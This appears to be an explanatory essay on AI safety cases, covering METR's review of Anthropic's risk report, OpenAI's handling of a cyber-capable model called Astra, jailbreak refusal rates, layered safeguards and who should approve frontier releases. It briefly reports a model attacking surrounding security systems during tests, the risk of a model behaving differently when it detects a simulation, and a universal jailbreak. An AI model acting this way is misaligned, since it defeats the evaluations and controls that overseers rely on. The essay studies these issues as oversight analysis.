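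METR had no reason to believe that Anthropic had pressed the five worried respondents hard, but it noted that following up only with them could bias the result. The wording could also bias it, since respondents read that the survey would help rule the next safety level in or out, and answered questions about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR recommended surveying more people, using neutral wording, and either offering an answer such as "<1% chance" or letting respondents give their own percentage.

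Even with a better survey, the argument would still have had two gaps. First, research might speed up enormously without full automation if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction. Second, Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for other dangerous fields. METR thought this was probably right, but the report contained no argument for it. Both gaps concern the first premise, since the report may have ruled out the wrong thing.

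METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. With only the evidence in the original report, METR would probably have disagreed. This is a weak position for a safety case, because a developer deciding whether to release a model doesn't yet have evidence from public use. METR began the review on 6 March and published it on 8 May. By then, Anthropic had introduced the much stronger Mythos Preview, which the review didn't cover.

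### When the dangerous ability is present

If a system has the dangerous ability, the developer has to argue that safeguards will keep people, and the system itself, from using that ability to do harm. Under Anthropic's recommendations for the industry, a safety case against sabotage may rely heavily on the model's limitations while the risk is merely plausible, but later it should also include monitoring, restrictions on what the model can access, and evidence that the model doesn't tend to deceive or sabotage its users.

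The same model can need stricter safeguards for some users than for others. In September Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and computer security, and Claude Mythos 5.1 has a different level of safeguards. An assessment of the model's abilities can't show that the general version is safe to sell, because that depends on whether the extra safeguards work.

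OpenAI had to change its argument in this way within weeks. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical threshold. A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

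OpenAI based this conclusion on a few days of tests and expert opinion. The next day, it paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. It also began to monitor every use of Astra as an agent, including during training and testing. It was sensible to act before there was proof, because an ability that strong could have caused damage inside the company while the tests continued.

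On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concluded that the model did meet the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a test of building attacks from known flaws, but it might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. Astra did far better on it than the previous model and used two flaws that nobody had known about. In sessions led by experts, it also took over a computer through a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary account.

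Showing that a system has an ability is much easier than showing that it doesn't. The experts needed only a few successes, and leaked answers can't explain an attack that used a previously unknown flaw. Strictly, one browser and one operating system are not "many" systems, so OpenAI still had to extrapolate. But treating the threshold as met was more cautious.

#### Evidence for the safeguards

Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) had described Critical as the level at which models are unsafe to release publicly. OpenAI nevertheless planned to release Astra, because it judged that the safeguards reduced the risk enough. It considered both the danger that an attacker would use the model and the danger that the model would take harmful actions nobody had authorised.

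Against attackers, OpenAI combined trained refusals with classifiers, monitoring of accounts and limits on who could use the most advanced abilities. On the company's set of jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but if each try were independent, ten tries would get past refusals alone about 59% of the time. The other layers matter a great deal. If a classifier caught 95% of what the model failed to refuse, and did so independently, only

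0.085 × 0.05 ≈ 0.4%

of requests would get through. If the jailbreaks that defeated the model also defeated the classifier, the figure would still be 8.5%. Testers therefore have to attack all the layers together.

To test for unauthorised actions, OpenAI gave models the hardest tasks from the hacking test involved in the Hugging Face attack and checked whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. This is strong evidence of improvement under these conditions. But a count of zero has the same limits as in a capability test, and Astra might behave differently if it recognised the simulation.

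A safety case based on safeguards has to show that they cover every route to harm, withstand attackers as skilled as the real ones, and are switched on wherever people use the model. The last condition is easy to overlook. Anthropic's contractor platforms, for example, ran for 11 months without the filters for biological weapons. The safeguards must also keep working as users share new jailbreaks, even if the model never changes.

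OpenAI released GPT-5.5 earlier in 2026, but AISI was unable to check the final configuration of the model's safeguards, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). AISI's experts had needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on almost any request. OpenAI reported that it had fixed the problem and that its outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked all verified serious jailbreaks. But OpenAI had changed the safeguard after AISI tested it, so AISI's result didn't apply to the version on sale.

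### Showing danger and ruling it out

OpenAI restricted Astra because it couldn't rule out danger. A different policy might restrict a model only after someone proves it is dangerous. Applied to the 95% interval around a test score, the first policy restricts a system unless the whole interval is below the threshold, and the second restricts it only if the whole interval is above. In June, the coding agent's interval ran from 23% to 41% and the threshold was 40%, so nobody had either shown that it was dangerous or ruled that out.

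The two policies make opposite errors. With 100 tasks and a threshold of 40%, the company can rule out danger only if the system solves 30 tasks or fewer, and can show danger only if it solves 50 or more. The table gives the chance that each policy reaches the wrong decision:

| True success rate | Restrict only if shown dangerous | Restrict unless danger is ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 35% (below the threshold) | Under 1% needlessly restricted | 83% needlessly restricted |
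| 45% (above the threshold) | 82% wrongly left unrestricted | Under 1% wrongly left unrestricted |

With 1,000 tasks, both of the large figures fall to about 10%. A developer that has to rule out danger therefore has good reason to pay for a larger test. If others have to prove danger, the developer benefits from a small or badly run test, because wide intervals make danger harder to prove and the system stays unrestricted.

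The better policy depends on what each error costs. Suppose that missing a real danger costs M, restricting a harmless system costs F, and p is the probability that the system is dangerous. Restricting it has the lower expected cost if

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M).

If missing a danger is 99 times as bad as acting when there is none, the developer should act once the probability of danger exceeds 1%. Anthropic's survey was nearly useless for this decision because its lowest answer option covered every probability from 0 to 50%.

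Needless restrictions do harm. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including network defense. If the policy applied to every conceivable danger, a developer could never release anything, because some small probability of harm always remains. The policy makes most sense when the possible harm is severe and irreversible, and the restriction is temporary or disrupts little. Pausing some internal work for a few weeks meets those conditions better than banning a model permanently.

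### Anthropic's research threshold

The two burdens of proof help explain the dispute over whether AI has sped up Anthropic's research enough to cross the company's threshold. According to Cotra, under the policy in force since July, the threshold is crossed if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and if the increase plausibly comes from AI automating that research.

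In September the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, as thezvi reports. That lower limit is a poor basis for ruling out a speed-up of 2. METR's November estimate was 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so it neither established nor ruled out a doubling of progress.

Cotra nevertheless thinks METR's findings put Anthropic past the threshold. She notes that METR attributed most of the current speed-up to AI, which would satisfy the second condition. The first condition is less clear because METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy refers to the fastest earlier rate. If that rate was higher than the average for METR's period, the ratio would be lower. The evidence that might settle this is secret, and METR says much of what it saw has several plausible interpretations.

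Kwa (2026), another METR researcher, had already tried to estimate the effect from public figures. He started from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Under several standard economic models, he calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He assumed that a line of code was worth as much as before, and noted that some of his colleagues disagreed with his conclusion.

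Even if he is right, doubling researchers' output doesn't double progress. Cotra uses a model much like Tadepalli's, in which algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour if computing power stays the same, so doubling labour makes algorithmic progress only about 1.4 times as fast. Overall progress also depends on training compute. Cotra estimates that doubling the overall pace through better algorithms alone would require algorithmic progress two to three times as fast, and so four to nine times as much labour. She thinks it may now take about ten times as much, because the easier discoveries run out sooner when research speeds up. Kwa's minimum of two is consistent with a tenfold increase but is far from proving one.

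Early in November, Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 5 November, co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report in the coming weeks on where the company stood against its policy, in a statement printed by ETV Bharat. Five days later, in the filing that Zinner examines, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models.

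The argument from inability concerns what one system can do, so it doesn't rule out research speeding up because hundreds of people use several systems at once. A developer could correctly clear every model and still cross a threshold set for the whole company.

### Leaving the judgement to the developer

Developers know the most about their systems because they have the unreleased models, the training records and staff who use the models all day. METR could estimate Anthropic's acceleration only because the company supplied the data and its researchers' time. Developers can also act fast. OpenAI restricted Astra the day after reaching its own conclusion, while METR's review of the February risk report took nine weeks. Some of the evidence is also dangerous to share, and each extra reader increases the chance of a leak.

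On the other hand, the developer loses money if it decides that its product isn't safe. It also chooses the tests, sets the threshold, decides how much elicitation is enough and can change the policy afterwards. Its judgement can be biased without anyone being dishonest. In the February survey, each choice of wording probably seemed harmless to the people who made it, but METR found several that made the model look less capable.

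In a Transformer article about GPT-5.5, Shakeel Hashim argues that a private company should not have the final say on releases that affect national security. He accepts that the model may well have been safe, but objects that the public had only OpenAI's word for it and that the company did not have to follow an outside tester's advice. Internal checks can also go unused. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, had the authority to request an outside review of the August risk report but had not done so, according to thezvi.

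An outside body with the power to decide could also get it wrong. It might lack expertise, take months over an urgent case or give in to political pressure. It could be too strict, since people would blame it for a disaster but rarely for delaying a useful product. It would also have to rely on the developer for much of its evidence, and its authority would achieve little without access to that evidence.

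The developer and an outside body can share the decision. A developer that suspects danger should be free to add safeguards or pause work immediately, as OpenAI did in August, because an unnecessary precaution does relatively little harm and waiting for outside approval would only cause delay. The case for outside approval is strongest when a developer wants to release a frontier model on the grounds that it lacks a dangerous ability or that its safeguards are good enough. The developer would write the safety case, and the outside body would test the final configuration and could reject it. AISI had neither access to the final configuration nor the power to reject it when OpenAI released GPT-5.5.
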